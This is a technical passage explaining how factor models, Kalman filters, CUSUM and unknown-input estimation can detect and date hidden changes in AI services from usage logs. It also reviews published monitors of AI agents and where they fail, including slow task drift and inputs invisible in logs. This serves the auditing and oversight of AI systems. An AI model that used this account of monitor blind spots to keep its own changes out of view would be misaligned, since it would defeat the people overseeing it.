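With two or more factors, any rotation of them fits the data equally well. Let f and g be two uncorrelated drivers, each with variance 1, and define the mixtures (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2. A series with loadings of 0.6 on f and 0.2 on g has loadings of 0.57 and 0.28 on the mixtures. The mixtures are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and they reproduce every value in the panel just as f and g do. Principal component analysis picks the rotation in which the first factor explains as much variance as possible, but the real drivers may not be arranged that way.

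Barigozzi and Hallin regard the freedom to choose a rotation as valuable, since it lets researchers choose factors that are easy to interpret. That is reasonable in forecasting, where any rotation gives the same forecast, but it is a problem for an investigator who wants to know whether one estimated factor shifted when a particular change occurred.

Outside knowledge can determine the rotation. Suppose one driver is a chat product's system prompt and the other is a serving fault that affects every request. Probes sent through the API do not carry that prompt, so their loading on the prompt driver must be zero. If the probes respond to the serving fault and the two drivers are uncorrelated, only one rotation meets this condition, apart from the signs of the drivers.

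### The limit for weak drivers

Some drivers are too weak for principal components to find. Even when N series have nothing in common, their sample correlations are not exactly zero. In a large panel of pure noise with a variance of 1, the true eigenvalues are all 1, but the largest sample eigenvalue is close to the noise edge, (1 + √γ)², where γ = N/T.

Now add a driver of strength θ = Σλ_i². Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, prove that the largest eigenvalue rises above the noise edge only if θ is greater than √γ. Above that limit, as the panel grows:

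- the largest sample eigenvalue approaches (1 + θ)(γ + θ)/θ
- the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true loadings approaches 1 − γ(1 + θ)/(θ(θ + γ))
- the squared correlation between the estimated and true paths approaches 1 − (γ + θ)/(θ(θ + 1))

Below the limit, both measures of accuracy are zero, and the first principal component has nothing to do with the driver.

With 50 series and 200 days, γ is 0.25, the noise edge is 2.25 and the limit for θ is 0.5. If all the loadings are equal, a driver at the limit has λ² = 0.5/50 = 0.01, so it explains about 1% of each series' variance. The next table shows how the estimates improve as the driver gets stronger.

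| Loading of each series | Share of each series' variance | Strength θ | Largest eigenvalue | Accuracy of loadings | Accuracy of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.14 | 2.0% | 1 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 3.8% | 2 | 3.375 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 0.32 | 9.1% | 5 | 6.30 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

A driver that explains 4% of the variance would be almost invisible in a plot of any one series, but its eigenvalue in this panel is 50% above the noise edge.

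The criterion from Bai and Ng would miss the driver. The first component removes 3.375/52 = 6.5% of the total variance, which lowers ln V by 0.067, less than the penalty of 0.098. With these dimensions, the driver would have to explain about 7% of each series' variance before the criterion selected it. An auditor looking for a weak driver should therefore compare the largest eigenvalue with the noise edge directly, although this makes false alarms more likely when the series' own noise is correlated.

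### Recent work near the limit

García-Medina (2026), in *Iterative detection of global factors near the BBP phase transition*, presents an algorithm meant to find factors just above the limit, which mathematicians call the BBP transition. The algorithm estimates the noise level from the median eigenvalue and counts the largest eigenvalue as a factor only if it is above the resulting noise edge. It then removes that eigenvalue, estimates the noise again and tests the next one.

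It also requires each factor to involve many series, as measured by the participation ratio, 1/Σu_i⁴, where u_i are the weights in the eigenvector. If m series contribute equally and the rest not at all, the ratio is m. García-Medina rejects factors with a ratio below 0.3 times the number of series. The ten series with a shared denominator would have a ratio of 10 out of 50, or 0.2, and would fail. The driver with loadings of 0.2 would score about 0.6 and pass. But the filter could also reject a fault that affected only sessions resumed after an hour idle, because such a fault might move only a few series.

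In simulations with one strong and three weak factors, and twice as many days as series, the algorithm found all four factors with about 400 series. Onatski's test, a standard method, still missed some with 800. On the daily returns of 417 large American companies, the algorithm found a median of seven factors, while Onatski's test mostly found one.

The simulations are better evidence than the stock returns, because the true number of factors in the stock market is unknown. But their design favours the new algorithm, since every simulated series has independent noise of equal variance. Stock returns of companies in the same industry move together, so some of the seven factors could be industry effects. García-Medina warns against reading statistical factors directly as economic ones.

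### More series or more days

With equal loadings, the detection limit is a share of about 1/√(NT) of each series' variance. For detection alone, doubling the number of series is therefore as good as doubling the number of days, provided the new series respond as strongly as the old ones. For estimating the driver, the two choices have different effects, as the formulas show for loadings of 0.2:

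| Panel | Strength as a multiple of the limit | Accuracy of loadings | Accuracy of path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 series, 200 days | 4.0 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| 50 series, 400 days | 5.7 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| 100 series, 200 days | 5.7 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 100 series, 200 days, but half do not respond | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

Adding series makes the estimated path of the driver much more accurate, so it is the better choice for an auditor who wants to date a change. Adding days mainly improves the loadings, so it is more useful for finding out which behaviours the driver affects. Adding 50 series that do not respond to the driver makes the estimates of both the path and the loadings worse. It is easy to calculate hundreds of quantities from the same logs, but many of them will either not respond to the driver or share noise with series already in the panel. Probes of other endpoints, or logs from other users,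 are more likely to have independent noise.

Extra days help only if the driver keeps varying during them. *Linear Regression with Common Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that a factor can be weak because its loadings are small, because it hardly moves, or both. Anthropic's extra line in the Claude Code system prompt lasted four days. In a panel of 50 series and 200 days, a four-day change is detectable if it shifts every series by more than 0.71 standard deviations of that series' noise. With 400 days, the threshold rises to 0.85 because the additional days contain only noise. In a 20-day window around the change, it falls to 0.44. An auditor who does not know the date could try many short windows, but would have to correct for the number of tests.

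Analysts face a similar trade-off when they replace levels with day-to-day changes to remove coincident trends. Suppose a setting changes once, halfway through 200 days, and affects 50 series whose noise is independent from day to day. In levels, principal components can detect a shift of just over 0.2 standard deviations. In day-to-day changes, the whole shift falls on one day and the noise variance doubles, so the shift has to be about 2 standard deviations to be detected.

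Ammon, Hartl and Tschernig (2026), in *Estimation and Model Selection in Factor Models with Long Memory*, prove a related result for slow-moving factors. Even when these factors have no more variance than the others, the analyst can find them in levels, but differencing can make them undetectable. In 66 years of monthly temperatures from 308 European weather stations, the Bai–Ng criterion selected two factors in levels and one after differencing. The theory assumes that each series' own noise has no trend. If the noise does trend, unrelated series can produce spurious factors in levels.

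### Comparing two halves of the panel

A simple check on an estimated factor is to split the series into two groups, estimate the factor separately from each, and correlate the two estimates. The sign of the correlation does not matter, because each factor's sign is arbitrary. If the first component in each group is only noise, the two estimates should be nearly uncorrelated.

In the example with loadings of 0.2, each half has 25 series and a strength of 1. The squared correlation between each half's estimated path and the true path is then 0.44, and the expected correlation between the two estimates is also 0.44. Two unrelated paths over 200 days would typically have a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative, so the agreement between the halves would be clear even though neither recovers the driver well.

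When dividing the panel into halves, the auditor should keep series with a shared denominator together, or their common noise will look like a common driver. A stronger test would put one user's logs in one half and an unrelated user's in the other, so that neither user's habits nor influences between the series could explain agreement between the halves.

This check can fail if each half has a stronger driver of its own, such as each user's workload, because the first principal component will track that driver instead of the shared one. Canonical correlation analysis (Hotelling, 1936) instead chooses a weighted sum of each half so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) gives the example of a phone near the boundary between two mobile cells. Its signal is the only one that both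 base stations receive, though each receives it much more faintly than the signals from nearby phones.

Karakasis and Saad also warn that searching for the best weights can produce a high correlation even when the series share no driver. With 200 days of data and 25 series of pure noise in each half of the panel, the best pair of weighted sums has a correlation of about 0.66, higher than the 0.44 that a real driver produced in the simpler check. The auditor should therefore choose the weights on one part of the period and measure the correlation on another.

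### Natural latents

The comparison of halves is closely related to a theory about when different observers must arrive at the same hidden variable. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two observers who make identical predictions about some data but explain the data with different hidden variables. They divide the data into parts and define a natural latent as a hidden variable that meets two conditions:

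- **Mediation:** once the hidden variable is known, the parts are independent of one another.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough on its own to work out the hidden variable.

Temperature is an example of a common factor. Distant regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so an observer can learn it from any one of them. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in one region carry no information about those in another.

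Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy, because all the information the parts share has to pass through the mediating variable. If two observers each find a natural latent for the same parts, each can therefore calculate the other's from their own. The two latents may differ in sign or units but contain the same information. The theorem also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

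When a panel is divided in two, the factor model assumes mediation, at least if the noise specific to the series in one half is independent of that in the other. Comparing the halves tests redundancy. Redundancy is poor in the example because each half accounts for only 44% of the variance in the driver's path. Adding more series that respond to the driver would improve it.

Exact redundancy is rare. Information theorists studied similar conditions in the 1970s. Karakasis and Saad recount that Gács and Körner asked how much information two variables share, counting only what can be calculated from either variable alone. For most distributions of practical interest, that amount is zero.

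Separate parts of the data can agree much more closely on a coarser quantity. In another example from Wentworth and Lorell, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The two batches give slightly different estimates of the bias, but they almost certainly agree on whether heads or tails is more common, unless the bias is very close to one half. Similarly, two halves of a panel might give different estimates of a model's reasoning effort on a given day but agree on whether it was high or low. For a setting that changed only twice, as Claude Code's default effort did in spring 2026, knowing whether it was high or low each day would be enough to date both changes.

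## Tracking the driver over time with a Kalman filter

Principal component analysis does not use the order of the days, so shuffling the dates would leave each day's estimate unchanged. That wastes information if the driver is something like a default setting, which usually has the same value today as yesterday. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, combines each day's observations with a forecast based on earlier days. Engineers use it to track aircraft and ships, and economists use it to estimate factors.

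### The state-space form

A state-space model has one equation for how a hidden state evolves and one for how it produces the observations. For a panel with one common driver, these are

f_t = a f_(t−1) + w_t

x_it = λ_i f_t + e_it

In the first equation, the driver keeps a fraction a of its previous value and receives a random shock w_t with variance q. The closer a is to 1, the longer a change lasts. The second equation is the factor model again. The filter relies on the first equation to describe how the driver changes, so an input that can change in any way at any time requires a different method.

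The state can also include the driver's earlier values. A series that responds a day late then loads on f_(t−1), so the model needs only one driver where principal components would produce two factors.

### Forecast and correction

Take a single series with a loading of 1 and a noise variance of r. The filter stores an estimate of the driver, f̂, and the variance of its error, P. It updates both every day in two steps:

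1. **Forecast.** Multiply yesterday's estimate by a to get the forecast f̂⁻ = a f̂. Its error variance is P⁻ = a²P + q, because today's shock adds uncertainty.
2. **Correction.** Subtract the forecast from the observation to get the innovation, v = x − f̂⁻. Calculate the gain, K = P⁻/(P⁻ + r). The new estimate is f̂⁻ + Kv, and its error variance is (1 − K)P⁻.

The gain is the share of the innovation that goes into the new estimate. It is close to 1 when the forecast is much less certain than the observation, and close to 0 when the observation is mostly noise.

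An analyst with several series can first combine them into one weighted average, giving each series the weight λ_i/r_i, where r_i is its noise variance. If the noise is independent across series, this loses no information about the driver. The combined series has a loading of 1 and a noise variance of 1/Σ(λ_i²/r_i).

### An example by hand

Let a = 0.9 and q = 0.19. The driver's long-run variance is then 0.19/(1 − 0.81) = 1, the usual convention for a factor. The only series equals the driver plus noise with a variance of 1. Before any data arrive, the best estimate of the driver is 0, with an error variance of 1.

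| Day | Observation | Forecast | Forecast variance | Gain | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.540 | 0.595 | 0.373 | 0.413 | 0.373 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.372 | 0.492 | 0.330 | 0.579 | 0.330 |

The observations swing between 0.2 and 1.2, but the estimate stays between 0.4 and 0.6. The variance P settles near 0.304 after about six days. Setting today's variance equal to yesterday's gives 0.81P² + 0.38P − 0.19 = 0, and the positive root is this value. The gain settles at the same value because the noise variance is 1.

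Averaging ten such series reduces the noise variance to 0.1. The steady variance is then 0.071 and the gain 0.712, so the filter relies much more on the latest data.

The variances do not depend on the observations, so an auditor with rough values for a, q and r can work out before collecting any data how many series are needed for a given accuracy.

### A sudden step

Changes to an AI service often happen all at once. Suppose the driver jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimates are:

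| Day after the jump | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One series | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Ten series | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With one series, the estimate doesn't get clearly past halfway until the third day. A four-day change, like the line Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt, would be over by the time the estimate reached 0.69.

The one-series estimate also never rises above 0.81, because each forecast moves it a tenth of the way back to zero. Setting a to 1 models the driver as a random walk, which has no average to return to, and removes this shortfall. The estimate then reaches 0.88 on the fifth day and continues towards 1.

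If the driver has only a few possible settings, a hidden Markov model, whose state jumps between a fixed number of levels, may describe it better. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) fits one to sequences of benchmark results. For a Claude model on reasoning tasks, it finds three states with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The 95% state has a 97.8% chance of continuing from one task to the next, so it lasts about 45 tasks on average. The paper describes the states as statistical constructs, not internal states of the Claude model. They could reflect the order of the tasks as easily as a change in the service.

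### Using later data

The filter uses only data up to the day it is estimating, as live monitoring requires. An investigator looking back at a past incident also has the days that followed. The Kalman smoother uses them by working backwards from the last day:

smoothed f̂_t = f̂_t + J (smoothed f̂_(t+1) − f̂⁻_(t+1)), where J = aP_t/P⁻_(t+1)

If the next day's smoothed estimate is above the filter's forecast for that day, today's estimate goes up too. In the one-series example, J is 0.63. The table compares the error variances. It includes the earlier panel of 50 series with loadings of 0.2, which is equivalent to one series with a noise variance of 0.5.

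| | That day's data only | Past data too (filter) | Past and later data (smoother) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series | 0.500 | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Ten series | 0.091 | 0.071 | 0.059 |
| 50 series with loadings of 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.209 | 0.152 |

Data from other days help most when the panel has few series or the series respond weakly to the driver. Barigozzi and Luciani prove more generally that the difference between the filter and the smoother shrinks like 1/N as the number of series N grows.

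The smoother spreads a step over several days but does not delay it. In the one-series example, its average estimate is 0.37 on the day before the jump and 0.58 on the day of the jump, so it crosses the halfway point at the right time. The smoother is therefore better than the filter for dating a change.

### Gaps in the logs

Logs of AI systems are rarely complete. Users take weekends off, programs delete old sessions, and reads per edit is undefined on a day without edits. Basic principal component analysis needs a full table, but the Kalman filter can handle missing values without modification. If one series is missing, the correction uses the others. If every series is missing, the analyst skips the correction and keeps the forecast. In the one-series example, a weekend without data raises the error variance from 0.304 to 0.543, so the filter uses a larger gain for the next observation.

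Barigozzi and Trapin (2025) use this property in *Quasi maximum likelihood estimation of high-dimensional approximate dynamic matrix factor models* to forecast the volatility of many stocks from measures that are not all available for every stock. Their method accepts any pattern of gaps, but the reason for a gap still matters. If a programmer stops using the assistant whenever it works badly, the missing days are the ones when the driver was most extreme, and the estimates will understate the incident's severity.

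The analyst can handle days with little data by giving them a larger noise variance. *Kalman Meets Curriculum* (2026) shows how to do this for a success rate. It tracks how often a model in training solves a given problem, so that training can focus on problems of useful difficulty. A rate must lie between 0 and 1, so the filter uses the logarithm of the odds, which has no limits. For k attempts at a success rate of φ, the noise variance on this scale is 1/(kφ(1 − φ)). Ten attempts at a rate of 0.5 give a variance of 0.4, while ten at 0.95 give 2.1. The same approach would suit a series drawn from usage logs, such as the share of sessions that a user interrupts.

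### Estimating the parameters

The example assumed that a, the loadings and the noise variances were known. In practice the analyst has to estimate them along with the driver. If the driver's path were known, ordinary regressions would give the parameters, and if the parameters were known, the smoother would give the path. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Get starting values from principal components, and estimate a by regressing the first component on its own previous value.
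2. Run the smoother with the current parameters. This gives an estimate of the driver and an error variance for every day.
3. Regress each series on the smoothed driver to get new loadings and noise variances. Regress the smoothed driver on its previous value to get a new a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit barely improves.

The regressions need a correction, because the smoothed path varies less than the driver itself. The new loading of series i is

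λ_i = Σ f̂_t x_it / Σ (f̂_t² + P_t)

where f̂_t and P_t are the smoothed estimate and its error variance. In the one-series example, the smoothed path has a variance of only 0.782. Without P_t in the denominator, the loading would come out as 1/0.782 = 1.28 instead of 1.

The likelihood (the probability of the data under the model) never falls from one round to the next. The algorithm can still stop at a local maximum, so good starting values are important. Barigozzi and Luciani point out that the analyst can also impose restrictions in step 3. For example, the analyst could set the loading of API probes on a system-prompt driver to zero.

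### Treating correlated noise as uncorrelated

A panel of 100 series has 4,950 pairs, and estimating a noise covariance for each pair is impractical. The usual algorithm sets these covariances to zero and also ignores correlation over time within each series' noise. Statisticians call this quasi-maximum likelihood because it maximises a likelihood they know is wrong.

Barigozzi and Luciani prove that the estimated loadings and factors are still consistent, meaning that their errors shrink to zero as the panel grows. The main conditions are:

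- The number of series and the number of time points both go to infinity.
- The factors affect the panel as a whole, so that their eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of series.
- The noise correlations are weak enough that the largest eigenvalue of the noise stays below a fixed limit, however many series there are.
- The factors and the noise are stationary and uncorrelated with each other.
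- The analyst uses the right number of factors.

Ignoring correlations in the noise gives some series too much weight, but if those correlations are weak, the noise still averages out in a large panel. Barigozzi (2023), in *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models*, calls this a "blessing of dimensionality" because large panels usually make estimation harder. The theory covers only strong factors, so it does not guarantee this result for drivers near the detection limit.

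It also offers little assurance in a small panel. Suppose the noise in the ten series has pairwise correlations of 0.3, perhaps because they share a denominator. The noise variance of their average is then 0.37, not 0.1. A filter that ignores the correlations gives an error variance of 0.071, but the true error variance is 0.218. Even a filter with the right noise model could only reduce it to 0.175. The main danger in ignoring the correlations is therefore overconfidence, more than a worse estimate of the path. Barigozzi and Luciani provide corrected standard errors for large panels.

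Log series often have trends, which the stationarity condition excludes. In *Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Non-Stationary Large Approximate Dynamic Factor Models*, Barigozzi and Luciani (2019) extend the method to panels where both the factors and the series' own noise can have trends. They prove consistency in this setting for the part of each series that the factors explain.

### Monitoring the innovations

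The filter's innovations also provide a running test of its model. If the model is correct, the innovations have a mean of zero and a variance that the filter has already calculated. In the one-series example, that variance is 0.436 for the forecast plus 1 for the noise, or 1.436. A disturbance that the model leaves out shifts the mean of the innovations away from zero. *Model-Based Detection of Anomalous Events in Submarine Cables* (2026) tests for this shift over a sliding window, using data from undersea cables fitted with strain sensors.

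The innovations should also be uncorrelated over time. *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics* (2026) proves that, if the measurement noise is uncorrelated over time and independent of the driver's shocks, the innovations are uncorrelated exactly when the shocks are. A run of innovations with the same sign therefore suggests that the law of motion is wrong or that a series' own noise persists from day to day. These checks are harder to interpret when a neural network supplies part of the filter, because the link between innovations and model failure then depends on the network's learned weights. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) explains this problem and trains a second network to detect changes.

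A small, lasting shift may not make any single innovation unusual. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the innovation divided by its standard deviation, and κ is an allowance, often half the shift the analyst wants to detect. The analyst raises an alarm when C exceeds a threshold chosen using data from a period without changes. With κ = 0.5, values of z_t of 0.4, 1.1, 0.9, 1.4 and 1.2 give sums of 0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.6. No single value is unusually large, but the sum keeps rising. A second sum with the signs reversed detects downward shifts. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) compares CUSUM with a chi-squared test, another standard check on a filter's innovations, for detecting faulty or hacked sensors.

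A filter that follows the driver can prevent CUSUM from detecting the change. After the jump from 0 to 1 in the one-series example, the average innovation is 0.83 standard deviations on the first day, 0.46 on the third and eventually 0.22. This falls below κ, which is 0.25, so the sum soon stops growing on average. An analyst could instead keep the forecast fixed at the old mean, so that the average innovation stays at 0.71 standard deviations for as long as the change lasts. But the driver's ordinary ups and downs then also accumulate, so the threshold has to be higher.

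### A pattern across series

Innovations can also help show whether several series changed for the same reason. *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults* (2026) shows that in a linear system, a fault adds a separate term to the innovations the filter would otherwise have produced. *A Robust Fault Detection Filter for Linear Time-Varying System with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2025) shows that when the fault acts on the hidden state, this term reaches each series through the matrix that links the state to the observations. In the factor model, that matrix contains the loadings.

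Suppose the driver unexpectedly jumps by 2 in the earlier example of four series with loadings of 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4. The four innovations shift by 1.6, 1.2, −1.0 and 0.8. A logging error in the third series would shift only the third innovation. A new driver would probably shift several, but in different proportions. The analyst can regress each day's innovations on the loadings to estimate the size of the jump, then check whether the residuals are too large to be noise. One series influencing the others could also produce innovations roughly proportional to the loadings, so this pattern does not prove that the cause is hidden.

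Some correlation between innovations is normal, because all the series share the same error in the forecast of the driver. In the ten-series example, any two innovations have a correlation of 0.2 even when the model is right, so the analyst should test for correlation above that level.

### Monitors tried on AI agents

Nobody appears to have applied this loading-based test to a panel of AI logs, but researchers have tried simpler monitors based on forecast errors. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested one on 2,823 runs of AI agents. Most of these runs had either deliberately injected failures or no failures. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, forecasts three groups of measurements at each step: the content of the output, the model's uncertainty about its words, and details of the action taken. The monitor keeps a separate CUSUM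 of the forecast errors for each group and raises an alarm if any CUSUM passes a threshold.

Depending on the set of runs, the monitor caught 48–100% of agents stuck in loops but at most 20% of cases where a tool returned the wrong document. It also missed slow drift away from the task, because each step was still predictable from the one before.

Using the highest of the three sums works well for detecting a fault that strongly affects one group. A weighted average of all the series would be better for detecting a common driver that moves every series slightly.

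The monitor also had to be recalibrated for each model. When it was calibrated on a Qwen model and applied to a Llama model, its AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and it raised alarms on 75% of the Llama model's healthy runs. Recalibration increased the AUC to 0.885. For Dubey, the alarms on healthy runs were false, but an auditor looking for an unannounced change of model would want a monitor to react this way.

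*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows how little a single conversation can reveal. In 100-turn conversations about changing budgets and inventories, three models' accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within roughly 20 turns, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began at the first turn, so there was no normal period for calibrating a monitor. One model's repeated answers to the same question became more alike as its accuracy fell. An analyst of coding logs should therefore compare sessions of similar length, because otherwise a move to longer sessions could look like a change in the service.

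Şenol also derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a simple threshold test can detect:

δ = (z_α σ_0 + z_β σ_1)/√(mW)

Here m is the number of conversations, W is the number of recent turns in the average, and σ_0 and σ_1 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the fall in accuracy. The constants z_α and z_β are 1.645 and 0.84 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection. With accuracy starting at 0.8 and a window of 20 turns, the smallest detectable fall is 0.24 for one conversation, 0.10 for six and 0.05 for 18. Allowing for repeated testing over 67 turns raises these to 0.38, 0.15 and 0.09. In simulations of the detectors, one conversation was enough to detect only falls of about 0.5. Pooling conversations helps for the same reason as adding series to a panel, if the change affects them all at once.

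One company has run a Kalman filter on agents in production. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) combines 20 measurements into a single health score out of 100 and forecasts it eight hours ahead. Over 15 days, a simpler exponential forecast clearly beat the Kalman filter. Liu attributes this to the filter's assumption that the process is stationary, which meant it tended to forecast a steady or recovering score when the score was falling. The exponential method got the direction right 76.8% of the time, but the score fell in 76.8% of cases, so always forecasting a fall would have done as well. The trial included only two episodes of degradation, and Liu's company makes the software that supplied most of the measurements.

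### The "Kalman-inspired" monitor

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) uses the Kalman filter's idea of an innovation but not its equations for gain and variance. The monitored agent answers questions by searching for text passages. It represents its current understanding of the question as a vector, which also serves as its forecast of the next passage's topic. A language model converts the retrieved passage into a vector too. The innovation is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular.

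Or's method squares the innovation, divides it by its typical size in normal operation, and averages the result over the last three steps. When this average exceeds the 95th percentile from normal runs, the method flags "cognitive drift" and triggers a recovery procedure, which can switch to another search tool, make the agent respond less to new evidence, or return it to an earlier state.

The test used 120 episodes of 30 steps each, with questions from the HotpotQA dataset. From the fifth step on, the search tool received a query that belonged to a different question, so it returned genuine but irrelevant passages. This resembles a routing fault in a deployed system. The monitor detected drift in 79% of episodes, after 7.8 steps on average. Only 3% of the detected episodes, about three, recovered.

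The detection rate is difficult to interpret, partly because Or gives no false-alarm rate for undisturbed episodes. In the published algorithm, the recovery procedure starts only after an alarm, so changing it should not affect how often the first alarm occurs. Yet the detection rate was 7% for an agent with no recovery procedure and 100% for two versions with part of the procedure removed. According to Or, the rate was 7% because the agent adapted to the irrelevant passages, which made its innovations shrink. A Kalman filter has the same problem when it follows a step until CUSUM can no longer detect it.

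Even a reliable version would monitor only one series for one agent, so it could not distinguish a fault in a shared search tool from a problem with a single question. Comparing the innovations of many agents that use the same tool would better test for a common cause.

### Kalman equations inside language models

Other recent work applies Kalman equations to language models, where the hidden state is something different. *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) presents a layer that can replace attention, the part of a model that relates each word to earlier ones. The layer treats each token as a noisy observation and updates a running summary of the text, giving more weight to tokens that carry more information. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) describes learning from examples in a prompt as Kalman filtering, where the hidden state is a small set of parameters that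 adapt an otherwise unchanged model to the task.

Both estimate quantities within the model from the text or examples it receives. Neither would estimate a provider's switch to a different model or to lower numerical precision. To track those changes, an analyst would still need a filter outside the model that uses the service's logs as its observations.

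## Separating an outside input from the system's own dynamics

A Kalman filter needs a law of motion for the hidden driver, such as "today's value is 90% of yesterday's plus a random shock". A system prompt follows no such law, because someone edits it and its past values don't show when the edit will come or how large its effect will be. Control engineers call such an influence an unknown input, and since at least 1987 they have built filters that assume nothing about how it changes. *A Unified Filter for Simultaneous Input and State Estimation* (Yong, Zhu and Frazzoli, 2013) gives the example of a car approaching a junction, where another motorist's steering and braking are unknown inputs to the motion of that motorist's vehicle.

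### Solving for the input

The model separates a hidden state, which has dynamics of its own, from the inputs that push it:

x_(t+1) = A x_t + G d_t + w_t

y_t = C x_t + v_t

Here x_t is the hidden state, y_t contains the log series for day t, and d_t contains the unknown inputs. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, G describes how each input changes the state, and C describes how the state affects each series. The noise terms are w_t and v_t.

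Suppose the analyst has an unbiased estimate of yesterday's state, x̂_(t−1). With no input, the forecast of today's observations would be C A x̂_(t−1). Substituting the two equations into the innovation gives

y_t − C A x̂_(t−1) = C G d_(t−1) + C A (x_(t−1) − x̂_(t−1)) + C w_(t−1) + v_t

The last three terms average zero, so any systematic part of the innovation comes from the input. If there are as many series as inputs and the matrix CG has an inverse, the estimate is

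d̂_(t−1) = (CG)⁻¹ (y_t − C A x̂_(t−1))

When there are more series than inputs, the analyst computes the input estimate d̂_(t−1) by regressing the innovation on the columns of CG, giving less weight to noisy series. The filter then adds G d̂_(t−1) to the state forecast and uses the remaining innovation for an ordinary Kalman correction.

For example, suppose a new line in a system prompt makes a coding assistant introduce one extra bug a day, and the user fixes half of the extra bugs each day. Then A = 0.5, and G and C are both 1. The line is in force on days 1 to 4. Without noise, the results are:

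| Day | Extra bugs open | Estimated input on the previous day | Same estimate, wrongly assuming A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0 | −0.38 |

The number of open bugs peaks on day 5, after the line is gone, and takes days to return to normal, but the estimated input stops when the line does. This result depends on knowing A. In the last column, which uses the wrong value, a steady input seems to fade, and a second input of the opposite sign appears after the real one has ended.

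The estimates come a day late because each day's input first affects the next day's observations. If an input affects the series immediately, a variant of the filter estimates it without delay. If the input takes two days to reach any series, CG is zero and the analyst has to wait for the later observations.

Assuming nothing about the input also makes the estimates noisy. If the bug count has measurement noise of one bug, each day's estimate has a standard error of √(1 + 0.5²) = 1.12, which is larger than the input. Averaging ten series with independent noise would reduce this to 0.35. Averaging one series' estimates over the four days would do the same, but only if the analyst already knew the dates. Abooshahab, Alyaseen and colleagues (2020), in *Simultaneous input & state estimation, singular filtering and stability*, connect this filter to the previous method by explaining that, when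 stable, it is a Kalman filter that treats the input as random noise with unlimited variance, so it cannot use one day's input to improve the estimate for the next.

### Enough informative series

The calculation works only if the rank of CG equals the number of inputs. There must therefore be at least as many series as inputs, and the inputs must affect the series in different proportions.

Suppose a prompt line immediately lowers reads per edit by 2 and raises interruptions by 1, while reducing the effort setting lowers reads per edit by 4 and raises interruptions by 2. There are two series and two inputs, but the columns of CG are proportional, so its rank is 1. One unit of lower effort has the same effect on both series as two units of the prompt line, so we can't tell them apart from these data. A third series helps only if its responses to the prompt line and to lower effort are not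 also in the ratio 1 to 2.

Abooshahab and colleagues show that when there are exactly as many series as inputs, the filter fits every observation perfectly, so no innovation remains after it has estimated the input. The analyst then loses the usual test of whether the model is right, and a logging error in one series looks like an input. With more series than inputs, part of the innovation is unaffected by the inputs and can still reveal a faulty model.

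### Inputs that leave no trace

Some inputs can't be detected even with perfect data. Suppose an assistant's log records only the ratio of file reads to edits. On an ordinary day the assistant makes 66 reads and 10 edits, a ratio of 6.6. If a hidden input doubles both, the ratio doesn't change.

This example fits the model once we take logarithms. The state consists of log reads and log edits, the input adds the same amount to both, and the observed series is their difference, the log of the ratio. CG is therefore 1 − 1 = 0. If the two effects fade at the same rate, the input never changes the ratio. If 50% of the effect on log reads remains after a day but 80% of the effect on log edits does, a one-day input that doubles both counts lowers the ratio by 19% the day after the doubling. The simplest remedy is to keep the counts as well as the ratio.

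An input can also be invisible because its effects on different days cancel out. Suppose a setting affects a series only while it is in force, and the analyst keeps only the day-to-day changes. If the setting was in force before the log began and never changes, its effect cancels when each day's value is subtracted from the next.

The general concept is an invariant zero, a number z for which some input that is multiplied by z at every step produces no output if the system starts in the right hidden state. In the example with day-to-day changes, z = 1, because the invisible input is constant. If z is between −1 and 1, the invisible input fades and does little harm, but if z is 2, the input doubles every day without appearing in the log.

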